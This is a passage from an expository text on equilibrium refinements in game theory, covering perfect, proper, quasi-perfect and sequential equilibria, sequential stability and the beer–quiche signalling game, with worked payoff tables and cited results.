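|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
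| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **B** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

There are three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). (B, R) is not perfect, because any tremble by player 2 towards L or C makes M better than B, so player 1 switches to M.

The middle equilibrium is more interesting. Suppose that player 2 intends C but slips into L with probability $l$ and into R with probability $r$. Player 1 then expects $l-9r$ from T and $-7r$ from M. M is a best response if

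$$-7r \ \ge\ l-9r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,l.$$

The game is symmetric, so the same condition applies to player 1's slips. (M, C) is therefore perfect, but only trembles in which R is at least half as likely as L support it. Equal trembles meet this condition. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives both slips probability ε, which makes T worth −8ε and M worth −7ε.

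If player 1 almost always chooses M, playing L instead of C by mistake barely lowers player 2's payoff, while playing R instead lowers it by about 7. Myerson argued that people take more care to avoid the more harmful mistake. In an ε-proper profile, which is again fully mixed, an action that does worse than another has at most ε times the other's probability. R must then be far less likely than L, so $r$ falls below $l/2$ and T becomes strictly better than M. M can then have at most ε times the probability of T, which contradicts the assumption that player 1 almost always chooses M. Only (T, L) is proper, meaning that it is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to 0.

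If we delete B and R, T is never worse than M and is better against L, so (T, L) is the only perfect equilibrium. Adding these two actions makes (M, C) perfect, even though nobody wants to use them, because each player now has to guard against the other choosing one by mistake. Van Damme notes that the same can happen with actions that are worse than another whatever the opponent does, and it is hard to see why these should affect what rational players do.

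Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Real mistakes may not follow Myerson's rule, however. The rule uses only the ranking of the mistakes, so the worse of two actions must be vastly rarer whether it lowers the payoff by 7 more or by a millionth more. In their theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Selten instead made all mistakes equally likely, which would keep (M, C) in this game. Myerson's rule also compares only mistakes by the same player. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* adds comparisons between players: a mistake that doesn't lower the player's own payoff in equilibrium must be likelier than any mistake that does, even one made by another player. This makes no difference with two players but can rule out further equilibria with three or more.

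### One slip or two

In a game with several moves, we also have to decide what a slip is. The normal form of a game is the table that lists every complete strategy and the payoffs from each combination. A tremble in the normal form replaces one complete plan with another, whereas a tremble in the tree, or extensive form, replaces a single action. A version of an example from van Damme shows how much this can matter. Player 1 can take a safe option that gives both players 2. Otherwise both players see that player 1 has declined it, and they move simultaneously:

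| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Up is better than Down for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 should expect Up and choose Left. Player 1 should therefore decline the safe option and get 3. These choices form the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

The normal form has another perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 plays safe and player 2 plans Right. Player 1's complete strategies are "safe", "decline, then Up" and "decline, then Down". If player 1 intends "safe" but mistakenly plays "decline, then Down" at least as often as "decline, then Up", Right is a best response for player 2. If player 2 plans Right, player 1 gets 2 from playing safe and at most 1 from declining.

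In the tree, player 1 reaches Down only by making two separate mistakes, first declining the safe option and then choosing Down when intending Up. Even after the first mistake, the probability of the second becomes negligible as the trembles vanish, so player 2 can be almost sure of facing Up and must choose Left. Selten took this sort of discrepancy as proof that the normal form leaves out something essential. He replaced it with the agent normal form, in which a separate agent makes the decision at each information set and all of a player's agents share that player's payoffs. The perfect equilibria of the tree are exactly the perfect equilibria of this larger table.

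Whether a deviation is better described as a momentary slip or as a sign of a different plan depends on the players, and the mathematics doesn't determine which it is. But properness removes the unwanted equilibrium without using the game tree. If player 2 plans Right, "decline, then Down" gives player 1 less than "decline, then Up" (0 against 1), so properness requires it to be far less likely, and player 2 then prefers Left.

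Van Damme proved in 1984 that this holds generally, since a proper equilibrium of a normal form leads to sequentially rational play in every tree with that normal form. If action $c$ is worse than action $d$ at some information set, then for every plan that reaches the set and chooses $c$, a corresponding plan that chooses $d$ does better. Properness makes each plan that chooses $c$ much less likely than the corresponding better plan, so the probability of $c$ at that set vanishes. The converse fails. John Hillas's *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* (1996) gives a normal form with an equilibrium that passes van Damme's test in every corresponding tree but is not proper.

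### Should players allow for their own mistakes?

Selten's agents treat the other agents of the same player as they treat the agents of other players. A player therefore allows for mistakes she may make later, which can lead to odd choices.

Blume and Meier (2019) show this with a very small game in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*. Player 1 either keeps a decision or hands it to player 2. Whoever has it chooses between a good action, which gives both players 1, and a bad action, which gives both 0. If player 1 would choose badly by mistake with probability $e_1$ and player 2 with probability $e_2$, keeping the decision gives an expected payoff of $1-e_1$ and handing it over gives $1-e_2$. Handing it over is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium as long as player 1 is at least as likely to make a mistake as player 2.

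Yet the plan "keep it and choose well" guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1. Handing the decision over never gives more, and gives less if player 2 errs, so it is weakly dominated. Many game theorists regard avoiding weakly dominated strategies, called admissibility, as a minimum requirement of rational choice. Perfection guarantees admissibility in the normal form but not in the tree, where keeping the decision and choosing well are two separate moves.

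Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium also uses a sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to the equilibrium, but players disregard their own future mistakes. At each information set, the player's action must belong to a plan for the rest of the game that is optimal against the others' trembling play if the player carries it out without error. Play may still have reached that information set through the player's own past mistakes. In the small game, player 1 compares 1 with $1-e_2$ and keeps the decision.

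The two definitions can conflict completely. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) gives a two-player game in which each player has a dominant strategy, but the equilibrium in these strategies is not perfect in the tree. In Hillas and Kohlberg's presentation of the game, two players agree on what the right decision is and vote on who should make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for himself or herself, a fair coin toss determines who decides, and that person does not learn whether they were selected by the toss or by the vote. The right decision gives each player 10. A wrong decision gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

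Let player 1 make the wrong decision by mistake 2 per cent of the time and player 2 do so 1 per cent of the time. Leaving aside slips in the voting itself, player 1 expects to fall short of 10 by these amounts:

| Player 1's vote | Player 2 votes for herself | Player 2 votes for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| For himself, counting his own mistakes | 0.145 | 0.20 |
| For player 2, counting his own mistakes | 0.09 | 0 |
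| For himself, ignoring his own mistakes | 0.045 | 0 |
| For player 2, ignoring his own mistakes | 0.09 | 0 |

If player 1 counts his own mistakes, he votes for player 2 whatever she does. She then does best to vote for him, because the right decision follows automatically if each votes for the other. Whatever the error rates, voting for oneself can be optimal only for a player whose error rate is at most nine tenths of the other's. This cannot be true of both players, so in every perfect equilibrium at least one is certain to vote for the other.

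If player 1 ignores his own mistakes, voting for himself is never worse than voting for player 2, and it is better when she votes for herself. The same reasoning applies to player 2. The only quasi-perfect equilibrium, which is also the only admissible one, therefore has both players vote for themselves and plan to decide correctly. Mertens was amused that the concept with "quasi" in its name seemed to be the better one.

 

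Whether admissibility should decide the issue depends on what the trembles represent. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish real mistakes from slight uncertainty about what others will do. If the trembles represent uncertainty about others, players have no reason to allow for trembles in their own play, and quasi-perfection is the natural definition. If the mistakes are real, a surgeon whose hands shake is right to pass the operation to a steadier colleague, even though operating without a slip would be at least as good.

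Ignoring one's own possible mistakes also has a drawback, which Blume and Meier show with a one-player game. The player can take 1 immediately, or move on and then choose between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection allows her to move on because she is sure that she will choose correctly later. But if she could make a mistake, moving on risks leaving her with 0 and can't get her more than 1.

Blume and Meier propose perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players take their own future mistakes into account but treat them as infinitely less likely than those of others. Formally, we first let the trembles that players attribute to themselves shrink to zero while holding fixed those they attribute to others. We then let the trembles attributed to others shrink to zero as well. In the one-player game, the player's own mistakes are the only ones, so they break the tie and she takes 1 at once. In the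 game with the good and bad actions, player 2's mistakes are a much larger risk than player 1's own, so player 1 keeps the decision. Blume and Meier prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall, and that it avoids weakly dominated choices in both the normal form and the agent normal form.

In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the players' beliefs about mistakes contradict each other. Player 1 considers his own mistakes far rarer than player 2's, and player 2 believes the reverse. No single set of error rates fits both views, so the definition can describe how cautious players might reason but not how often they make mistakes. Quasi-perfect equilibrium also does not refine Selten's perfect equilibrium. In Mertens's game no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so no definition could refine both concepts.

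### Most payoffs make the definitions agree

These disagreements require coincidences in the payoffs. For a fixed game tree, the payoffs can be any numbers, one for each player at each end point. The game with the good and bad actions has four end points and two players, so its payoffs form a point in an eight-dimensional space. Player 1's dilemma requires the good action to be worth exactly the same to him whoever takes it, which confines the payoffs to a seven-dimensional subspace. If player 1 received 1.01 from player 2's good action, he would hand over the decision under either definition once mistakes were rare enough, whereas at 0.99 he would keep it.

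A result holds for generic payoffs if all the exceptions lie in a closed set of lower dimension, such as a line in a plane. Kreps and Wilson had shown that, for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. Blume and Zame strengthened this result in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (1989, published in 1994), showing that for generic payoffs the perfect and sequential equilibria have identical sets of strategy profiles.

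Their proof builds on Kreps and Wilson's description of sequential equilibria as limits of sequences along which the payoffs, as well as the trembles, may vary slightly. The two sets can differ only where a small change in payoffs makes the set of equilibria jump. Finitely many polynomial inequalities define all of these sets, so such jumps can occur only on a closed, lower-dimensional set of payoffs.

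Hillas, Kao and Schiff extended the equivalence to quasi-perfect equilibrium in a 2002 manuscript. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) proves the same result independently by another method. So for any game tree and generic payoffs, the perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria are the same strategy profiles, and whether players allow for their own mistakes doesn't change the set of equilibria.

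The choice of definition can matter in applied models because their payoffs are rarely a random draw and often contain ties. In an election, voters usually care about who wins and not about which ballots produced the result. A losing bidder in an ordinary auction pays nothing, whatever the bid was, and a card game may have only wins, losses and draws. Mertens's vote has nine end points but only three distinct pairs of payoffs. These ties are part of what the model describes, so an analyst who removes them is studying a different situation.

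There is also no neutral way to remove the ties. In Myerson's game, (M, C) depends on a tie between T and M when player 2 plays C, and on the matching tie for player 2. Raising both players' payoffs at (M, C) by a hundredth would make it survive every kind of small tremble, while lowering them by a hundredth would mean it was no longer a Nash equilibrium.

Generic payoffs in the tree do not give generic payoffs in the table. In the entry game, the entrant's strategy "out" leads to the same end point whether the incumbent plans to fight or to accommodate, so the table contains a tie whatever the payoffs are. Van Damme therefore warns that theorems about almost all normal forms may be of little use for games that start as trees. For example, almost every normal form has a finite number of equilibria, but the entry game has a continuum of equilibria in which the entrant stays out, and small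 changes to the game's six payoffs do not remove it.

### An argument from axioms

In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) propose three axioms that any reasonable method of selecting equilibria should satisfy. They define a solution as a connected set of Nash equilibria, and a method may select several such sets in a game. The first axiom requires every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game tree. Under the other two, adding strategies or players that are irrelevant to the original players' decisions must not change the solutions.

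They prove that, for generic payoffs, every solution that satisfies the axioms must contain a stable set in Mertens's sense. Roughly, this is a connected set of equilibria such that, for every small tremble, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the set, whereas a perfect equilibrium needs to survive only one sequence of vanishing trembles. So requiring a single well-behaved equilibrium, together with indifference to irrelevant additions, implies much stronger robustness.

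The theorem assumes quasi-perfection, so the case for quasi-perfection rests on the reasons for the first axiom. Govindan and Wilson prefer it to sequential equilibrium because it makes a player's plan admissible from each information set onwards, and to Selten's concept because of Mertens's examples. They say they would ideally have used sequential equilibrium, which they consider the mildest extension of backward induction to games with hidden moves, but that their proof needs the stronger condition.

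The generic equivalence does not close this gap. The theorem is about generic games, but its proof adds strategies and players to them, and the enlarged games can contain the ties that the equivalence excludes. Using Selten's perfection instead would not work either, because stable sets can fail that version of the axiom.

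## What if players are also only nearly optimal while mistakes vanish?

Trembles remove the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game only because Selten's players never ignore a small gain. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability $\eta$, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff before play by $2\eta$. An incumbent that tolerates a loss of that size can still plan to fight. Once entry has occurred, however, fighting lowers its payoff by 2, no matter how unlikely entry was.

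### How fast must the tolerance shrink?

Suppose the entrant plans to stay out but enters by mistake with probability $\eta$, and the incumbent plans to fight but accommodates by mistake with probability $\eta$. This profile is fully mixed. Before play, the entrant's expected loss from entering by mistake is less than $\eta$, and the incumbent's expected loss is $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, and it converges to "out, fight" as $\eta$ goes to zero.

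The same construction works for every Nash equilibrium of every finite game. Each player follows the equilibrium with probability $1-\eta$ at each information set and otherwise picks an action at random. Expected payoffs change by at most a constant times $\eta$, so nobody can gain more than a constant times $\eta$ by deviating. Adding trembles therefore rules out no Nash equilibrium if the tolerance applies before play. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove a more general result that also covers games with private information. For any equilibrium and any sequence of perturbations of the game, some sequence of ex ante ε-equilibria of the perturbed games converges to that equilibrium. They conclude that selecting an equilibrium by perturbing the game is not robust to slight departures from best responses.

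These results leave the tolerance free to be large relative to the tremble. Suppose instead that we fix the ratio between them. Every action in the entry game must have probability at least $\eta$, a player's loss counts only against strategies that respect this minimum, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ go to zero together. The entrant stays out only if the incumbent would fight with a probability of about 1/2 or more. Planning to fight half the time costs the incumbent about $\eta$, so the threat needs a tolerance at least that large:

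| Tolerance divided by tremble | Limits in which the entrant stays out |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| From 1 to 2 | Those in which the incumbent fights with probability between 1/2 and half the ratio |
| 2 or more | All of them, including a certain fight |

"Enter, accommodate" is a limit in every case.

In a longer game, the tolerance may have to shrink much faster. A change of action that gains $g$ at an information set raises the player's expected payoff before play by only $\rho g$, where $\rho$ is the probability of reaching that set. An ex ante tolerance of $\varepsilon$ therefore permits a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\rho$ at that set. If play reaches the set only after $k$ separate mistakes, $\rho$ is about $\eta^k$, so the tolerance has to be small compared with $\eta^k$. A tolerance of $\eta^2$ removes the threat in the entry game, but it would leave a threat that is reached only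 after three mistakes.

Measuring the loss once play has reached the decision, as in the perfect ε-equilibria of Mailath and colleagues, avoids the problem. The incumbent may then plan to fight with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$, whatever $\eta$ is, so the threat disappears as $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero at any rates.

### Sequential equilibrium without beliefs

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, base their definition on this measure. In a conditional ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy from an information set onwards, given that play has reached it:

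$$u_i(\beta_i',\beta_{-i}\mid I)\ \le\ u_i(\beta\mid I)+\varepsilon .$$

The condition applies to every information set $I$ that has positive probability under $\beta$, and to every alternative $\beta_i'$ for the rest of the game. Bayes' rule determines the player's beliefs at $I$, so the definition doesn't have to specify them.

By itself, this condition does not exclude "out, fight". If the entrant never enters, the incumbent's decision has probability zero, so the condition does not restrict it. Myerson and Reny point out that bad choices at such decisions matter even though they will probably never happen, because the bad choice expected there may be the reason another player avoids the decision. In a finite game, we can bring every decision under the condition by looking only at fully mixed profiles.

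Myerson and Reny's theorem states that, in a finite game where every chance move has positive probability, a strategy profile belongs to a sequential equilibrium if and only if it is a limit of fully mixed conditional ε-equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. They thought this result was easy to see but had not found it in earlier work. They wanted a definition that would extend to games with a continuum of actions, where no strategy can give every action positive probability. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck start from the same theorem in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026).

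The proof, in Myerson and Reny's *Supplement* (2020) to the paper, uses little more than continuity. Suppose first that $(\beta,\mu)$ is a sequential equilibrium. Since the beliefs are consistent, some sequence of fully mixed profiles $\beta_n$ converges to $\beta$, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for $\beta_n$ converge to $\mu$. No change of strategy is profitable at $(\beta,\mu)$, and the payoffs from each information set onwards vary continuously with strategies and beliefs. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no change of strategy gains more than $\varepsilon$ once $n$ is large enough, which makes $\beta_n$ a conditional ε-equilibrium.

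For the converse, suppose fully mixed conditional $\varepsilon_n$-equilibria $\beta_n$ converge to $\beta$ as $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero. Each $\beta_n$ generates beliefs by Bayes' rule. These beliefs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, so along some subsequence they converge to a belief system $\mu$, which is consistent by construction. Under $\beta_n$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon_n$ at any information set, so no player can gain anything in the limit, and $(\beta,\mu)$ is a sequential equilibrium.

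The theorem also shows why sequential equilibrium avoids the dispute over whether players should allow for their own mistakes. In Blume and Meier's game with the good and bad actions, the expected payoffs from keeping the decision and handing it over differ only by the gap between the two players' error rates. Once both rates are small enough, that gap is within any given tolerance, so sequential equilibrium allows both choices. In Mertens's game, each way of voting gives an expected payoff that falls short of the full 10 by an amount that vanishes with the error rates. Every combination of votes is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium, provided both players plan to decide correctly.

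### What exact optimality adds

Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, puts the trembles back into the definition, which makes the comparison with Selten's perfect equilibrium direct. Let $\xi(a)$ be the tremble of action $a$, and let $u(a\mid\beta)$ be the player's expected payoff from $a$, given that play has reached the information set where $a$ is available. A profile that respects the trembles is a sequential ε-equilibrium if

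$$\beta(a)>\xi(a)\quad\text{only if}\quad u(a\mid\beta)\ \ge\ u(a'\mid\beta)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every alternative } a'.$$

So players choose bad actions only by mistake, and any action they choose more often than mistakes require must have a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Dilmé proves that an outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium if and only if it is a limit of outcomes of such profiles for some sequences of trembles and tolerances that both go to zero. Setting every tolerance to exactly zero gives the outcomes of perfect equilibria instead. Perfect and sequential equilibrium thus differ only in whether players optimise exactly or nearly while mistakes still have positive probability.

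This result agrees with Kreps and Wilson's description of sequential equilibria, which uses small mistakes and slightly altered payoffs, because a tolerance for each action has the same effect as a small error in the payoffs. The tolerance also makes equilibria easier to check. To show that an equilibrium is perfect, one has to find strategies that are exactly optimal in a sequence of perturbed games. To show that it is sequential, one has to find a sequence of strategies that generates the beliefs, but test optimality only at the limit.

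### The mixture or each action?

A conditional ε-equilibrium limits the loss from a player's whole mixture, while a sequential ε-equilibrium limits the loss from each action that the player chooses with probability above its tremble. Suppose a player chooses an action worth 2 less than the best one with probability 0.001. The mixture loses 0.002, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, but the action loses 2. The sequential ε-equilibrium, which is stricter, allows this only if the action's tremble is also 0.001.

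The two rules lead to the same outcomes if we can choose the trembles to suit the equilibrium. Dilmé's proof relies on this freedom. It starts with any sequence of fully mixed profiles that supports a sequential equilibrium. For each action whose probability vanishes in the limit, it sets the tremble equal to the action's probability along the sequence. All the bad actions then count as mistakes, and the remaining actions are nearly optimal.

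The rules give different results if an outcome has to survive every sequence of vanishing trembles. Dilmé notes in a footnote that the rule for mixtures then still permits every sequential outcome. Suppose the profiles $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ support a sequential equilibrium, and take any sequence of vanishing trembles. Each $\beta_k$ gives every action positive probability, and the trembles eventually fall below these probabilities. So the players can use $\beta_1$ until the trembles are small enough for $\beta_2$, then use $\beta_2$ until they are small enough for $\beta_3$, and so on. They respect the trembles throughout, and their expected losses still go to zero.

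If the trembles make some error too rare to support the required beliefs, a player can deliberately make that error more often. As long as the error stays rare, it lowers the player's expected payoff only slightly, so the mixture remains nearly optimal. The rule for single actions prevents this, because deliberately choosing a bad action violates it no matter how rarely the player does so.

Under the rule for single actions, Dilmé calls an outcome sequentially stable if, for every sequence of vanishing trembles, there are tolerances ε going to zero and sequential ε-equilibria whose outcomes converge to it. Every sequentially stable outcome is a sequential equilibrium outcome, but some sequential equilibrium outcomes are not sequentially stable.

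### Beer or quiche

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps's beer–quiche game, from 1987, shows how much the difference between the rules can matter. Chance makes player 1 strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Player 1 knows which and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and then fights or runs. Player 1 gets 1 for the preferred breakfast (beer if strong, quiche if weak) and a further 2 if player 2 runs. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak player 1 or running from a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

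| Player 1's type | Beer, fight | Beer, run | Quiche, fight | Quiche, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Weak** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

There are two sequential outcomes. Both types of player 1 choose beer in one and quiche in the other. Either way, player 2 learns nothing from the breakfast and runs because player 1 is probably strong.

In the quiche outcome, the strong type gives up the breakfast it prefers because player 2 would fight after beer with a probability of at least 1/2. Beer is then worth at most 2 to the strong type. Player 2 is willing to fight only if a player 1 who drinks beer is at least as likely to be weak as strong. Strong types are nine times as common, so the weak type must be at least nine times as likely as the strong type to drink beer by mistake.

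Some trembles do have this property. Suppose that the weak type slips into beer once in a thousand times and the strong type once in a million. After beer, the probability that player 1 is weak is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.001}{0.1\times 0.001+0.9\times 0.000001}\ \approx\ 0.99,$$

and player 2 fights. Dilmé uses a sequence of this kind, in which the weak type's tremble is $1/(n+1)$ and the strong type's is the square of that. Players can optimise exactly along it, so the quiche outcome is perfect as well as sequential.

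Dilmé (2022), in *Lexicographic Numbers in Extensive Form Games*, shows how to do such calculations without sequences. The method writes $t$ for an infinitely small probability and keeps only the largest terms in any sum. If the weak type chooses beer by mistake with likelihood $t$ and the strong type with likelihood $t^2$, the likelihood of beer is $0.1t + 0.9t^2 = 0.1t$. All of it comes from the weak type, so a player 2 who sees beer is certain that player 1 is weak. Dilmé proves that calculations of this form generate exactly the consistent beliefs.

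Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rejects the quiche outcome because only the strong type could gain from drinking beer. The weak type gets 3 in the quiche outcome and at most 2 from beer, whatever player 2 does. The strong type gets 2 in the quiche outcome and could get 3 from beer. According to the criterion, player 2 should therefore give the weak type probability zero after seeing beer. Player 2 would then run, and the strong type would switch to beer. This argument assumes that the unexpected beer is a deliberate choice rather than a slip.

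Sequential stability also rules out the quiche outcome, but the argument starts from mistakes. Suppose the trembles are reversed, so that the strong type drinks beer by mistake once in a thousand times and the weak type once in a million. For player 2 to be nearly willing to fight after beer, the weak type would have to drink beer about nine times in a thousand. That is far more often than its tremble, so beer would have to be a nearly optimal choice for it. But the weak type gets about 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, a loss of at least about 1, which is more than any small tolerance allows. Player 2 therefore runs after beer, and the quiche outcome cannot be sustained.

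Under the rule for mixtures, the weak type could deliberately drink beer nine times in a thousand. Player 2 would then regard the two types as equally likely after beer and could fight half the time. Beer would be worth 1 to the weak type, about 2 less than quiche, so the weak type's average loss would be about 0.018. Repeating this construction with ever smaller trembles brings the average loss to zero, so the quiche outcome survives.

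The beer outcome passes the stricter test. Player 2 must be willing to fight often enough after quiche to deter the weak type, who gets 2 from beer. If the weak type's tremble towards quiche is at least nine times the strong type's, player 2 can fight for certain. If it is smaller, the weak type has to make up the difference by choosing quiche on purpose. It loses nothing by doing so if player 2 runs about half the time after quiche, because quiche is then also worth 2 to it. In the other outcome, the weak type cannot make up a shortage of beer in this way, because it would lose by choosing beer.

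Each outcome has to survive both patterns of mistakes, and only the beer outcome does, so the result requires no assumption about which type makes more mistakes. Quantal response models, by contrast, derive the relative frequency of mistakes from the payoffs.

Sequential stability can also reject outcomes that pass the intuitive criterion. In one of Dilmé's examples, a sender is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1 and can send a free message or a costly one. The receiver answers with a number from a fine grid, as close as possible to the probability that the sender is type 1. Type 0 gets 1 if the answer is at least 1/3, and type 1 gets 1 if it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. In one outcome, both types send the costly message and the receiver answers 1/2. This outcome passes the intuitive criterion and several stricter tests, which rule out a type only if some comparison of payoffs makes that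 type unlikely to have sent the message.

Suppose type 1 sends the free message by mistake much more often than type 0 does. If the free message came only from mistakes, the receiver would answer with a number close to 1, and type 0 would gain by sending it. For the outcome to survive, type 0 must therefore sometimes send the free message on purpose and be indifferent about doing so. The receiver must then randomise between two neighbouring numbers, one just below 1/3 and one just above. But both numbers lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so type 1 would get its full reward without sending the costly message. The outcome therefore fails, and only the outcome in which both types send the free message is sequentially stable.

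### One outcome or a set of equilibria

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens required robustness to every small tremble, but assumed that players optimize exactly. For every small tremble, the perturbed game has an exact equilibrium close to each of their stable sets, as it does for the stable sets Mertens defined later. Kohlberg and Mertens's sets are roughly the smallest sets of Nash equilibria with this property. Their trembles apply to complete plans, whereas Dilmé's apply to single actions.

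Kohlberg and Mertens used sets because often no single outcome survives every tremble if players optimise exactly. Dilmé illustrates this with a game of van Damme's in which player 1 chooses between two actions. After either one, player 2 has a good choice that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and a bad one that gives 0. Player 2 always intends the good choice. If mistakes are likelier after one of player 1's actions, an exact optimiser must choose the other, so no outcome survives both this case and its reverse. If the tolerance for suboptimal choices shrinks slowly enough as mistakes vanish, the difference between the error rates doesn't matter, and either action is sequentially stable.

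The main gain from allowing near-optimality is that every finite game has at least one sequentially stable outcome. The proof first changes the payoffs slightly to remove coincidental ties. With these altered payoffs, if a separate agent acts at each information set, some outcome is robust to all small trembles even under exact optimality. As the payoffs return to their original values, a sequence of such outcomes converges to an outcome of the original game. Strategies that are exactly optimal for the altered payoffs are nearly optimal for the original ones, so the vanishing tolerance allows them.

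Existence helps in applications because, if one sequence of trembles leaves a single possible outcome, that outcome must be the only sequentially stable one. In the beer–quiche game, the trembles in which the strong type slips more often leave only beer, so beer is the only sequentially stable outcome. Finding a stable set is harder, because one has to show that it is minimal among sets of equilibria that survive all small trembles. Dilmé gives this difficulty as the main reason applied work rarely uses stable sets.

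One drawback is that sequential stability rules out no Nash equilibrium in games where everyone moves once, simultaneously. Dilmé derives this from the result of Jackson and colleagues. Every decision point in such a game is reached with probability one, so conditioning on reaching it doesn't change expected payoffs, and vanishing mistakes change them by a vanishing amount. In Myerson's game with actions T, M and B, the equilibrium (B, R) gives both players −7 and is not even perfect. If player 2 plays L and C by mistake with probability $\eta$ each, B is worse than M by $16\eta$. This loss is within a tolerance for suboptimal play that vanishes more slowly than $\eta$, so (B, R) is sequentially stable.

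Replacing a game's tree with its normal form can therefore change which equilibria are sequentially stable. In the tree of the entry game, sequential stability removes the incumbent's threat to fight. In the normal form, the incumbent chooses its plan without knowing whether entry has occurred and loses only $2\eta$ by planning to fight, so "Out, fight" is sequentially stable. The order in which we draw simultaneous moves, however, does not affect sequential stability.

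Stable sets depend only on the normal form, which Kohlberg and Mertens considered a virtue, and they exclude weakly dominated strategies. But they can conflict with sequential rationality. Kohlberg and Mertens found a game with a stable set whose only outcome differs from that of the game's unique sequential equilibrium. In an example by Van Damme, the stable set's only outcome differs even from that of the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. Mertens's later definition corrects this but is much harder to apply.

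Sequential stability permits some weakly dominated choices, such as handing over the decision in Blume and Meier's game. Dilmé argues that the objection to allowing such choices depends on exact payoffs. For any small tremble, a slight increase in player 1's payoff from handing over the decision makes that choice strictly better than keeping it. This defence is strong if the payoffs are estimates, but less persuasive if the ties are part of what the model describes, as with votes or losing bids.

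For generic payoffs in signaling games like beer–quiche, where an informed player moves first and an uninformed one responds, an outcome is sequentially stable exactly when it is the common outcome of a stable set. Dilmé leaves open which other classes of games have this property.

### Separate limits in computation

*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) uses the same two quantities in a method for computing sequential equilibria, with $\varepsilon$ for the size of mistakes and $\gamma$ for the tolerance in payoffs. An ε-perfect γ-sequential equilibrium is fully mixed, and any action that is worse than another by more than $\gamma$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0$, this is Myerson's ε-perfect condition applied at each information set.

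Cao and Dang hold $\gamma$ fixed while $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, then let $\gamma$ go to zero. They prove that the resulting limits are exactly the sequential equilibria. In Blume and Meier's game, any fixed $\gamma$ eventually exceeds the difference between the two error rates, so player 1 may keep the decision or hand it over. If $\gamma$ were zero from the start, that difference would still matter, and the limits would be perfect equilibria.

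Keeping mistakes positive until the end also helps with the equations. Write $v(a)$ for the payoff from action $a$ given the player's beliefs, $V$ for the best payoff available at the information set and $\lambda(a)$ for the amount by which $a$ falls short. In a sequential equilibrium,

$$v(a)+\lambda(a)=V,\qquad \beta(a)\,\lambda(a)=0,\qquad \beta(a)\ge 0,\quad \lambda(a)\ge 0,$$

so an action is either optimal or unused. These conditions test one action at a time and keep the player's later choices fixed. Cao and Dang prove that this is sufficient when beliefs are consistent, which avoids a search over complete plans.

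Beliefs must also satisfy an equation: the probability of reaching the information set times the belief in a history equals the probability of that history. If play never reaches the set, both sides are zero, so any beliefs satisfy the equation. If every action has a small positive probability, the equation determines the beliefs at every information set.

Cao and Dang use their definition to find all sequential equilibria of small games by hand. For larger games, they construct an artificial game in which the player at each information set solves a problem with a single solution, then follow a smooth path of solutions from that game to a sequential equilibrium of the original one. They report that their MATLAB implementation was efficient in numerical tests. An earlier program by Theodore Turocy instead follows the path of logit quantal response equilibria, but Cao and Dang say it may not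 reach the desired accuracy.

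## Does it matter whether a deviation is a slip or a sign of a different player?

In the beer–quiche game, player 2 learns something about player 1's type from an unexpected breakfast, and player 1 does not move again. When a player who deviates will move again, the others have to predict that next move. They can treat the deviation as an isolated slip by a rational player who will choose well from now on, or as evidence that the player is irrational or has different payoffs from the ones they assumed.

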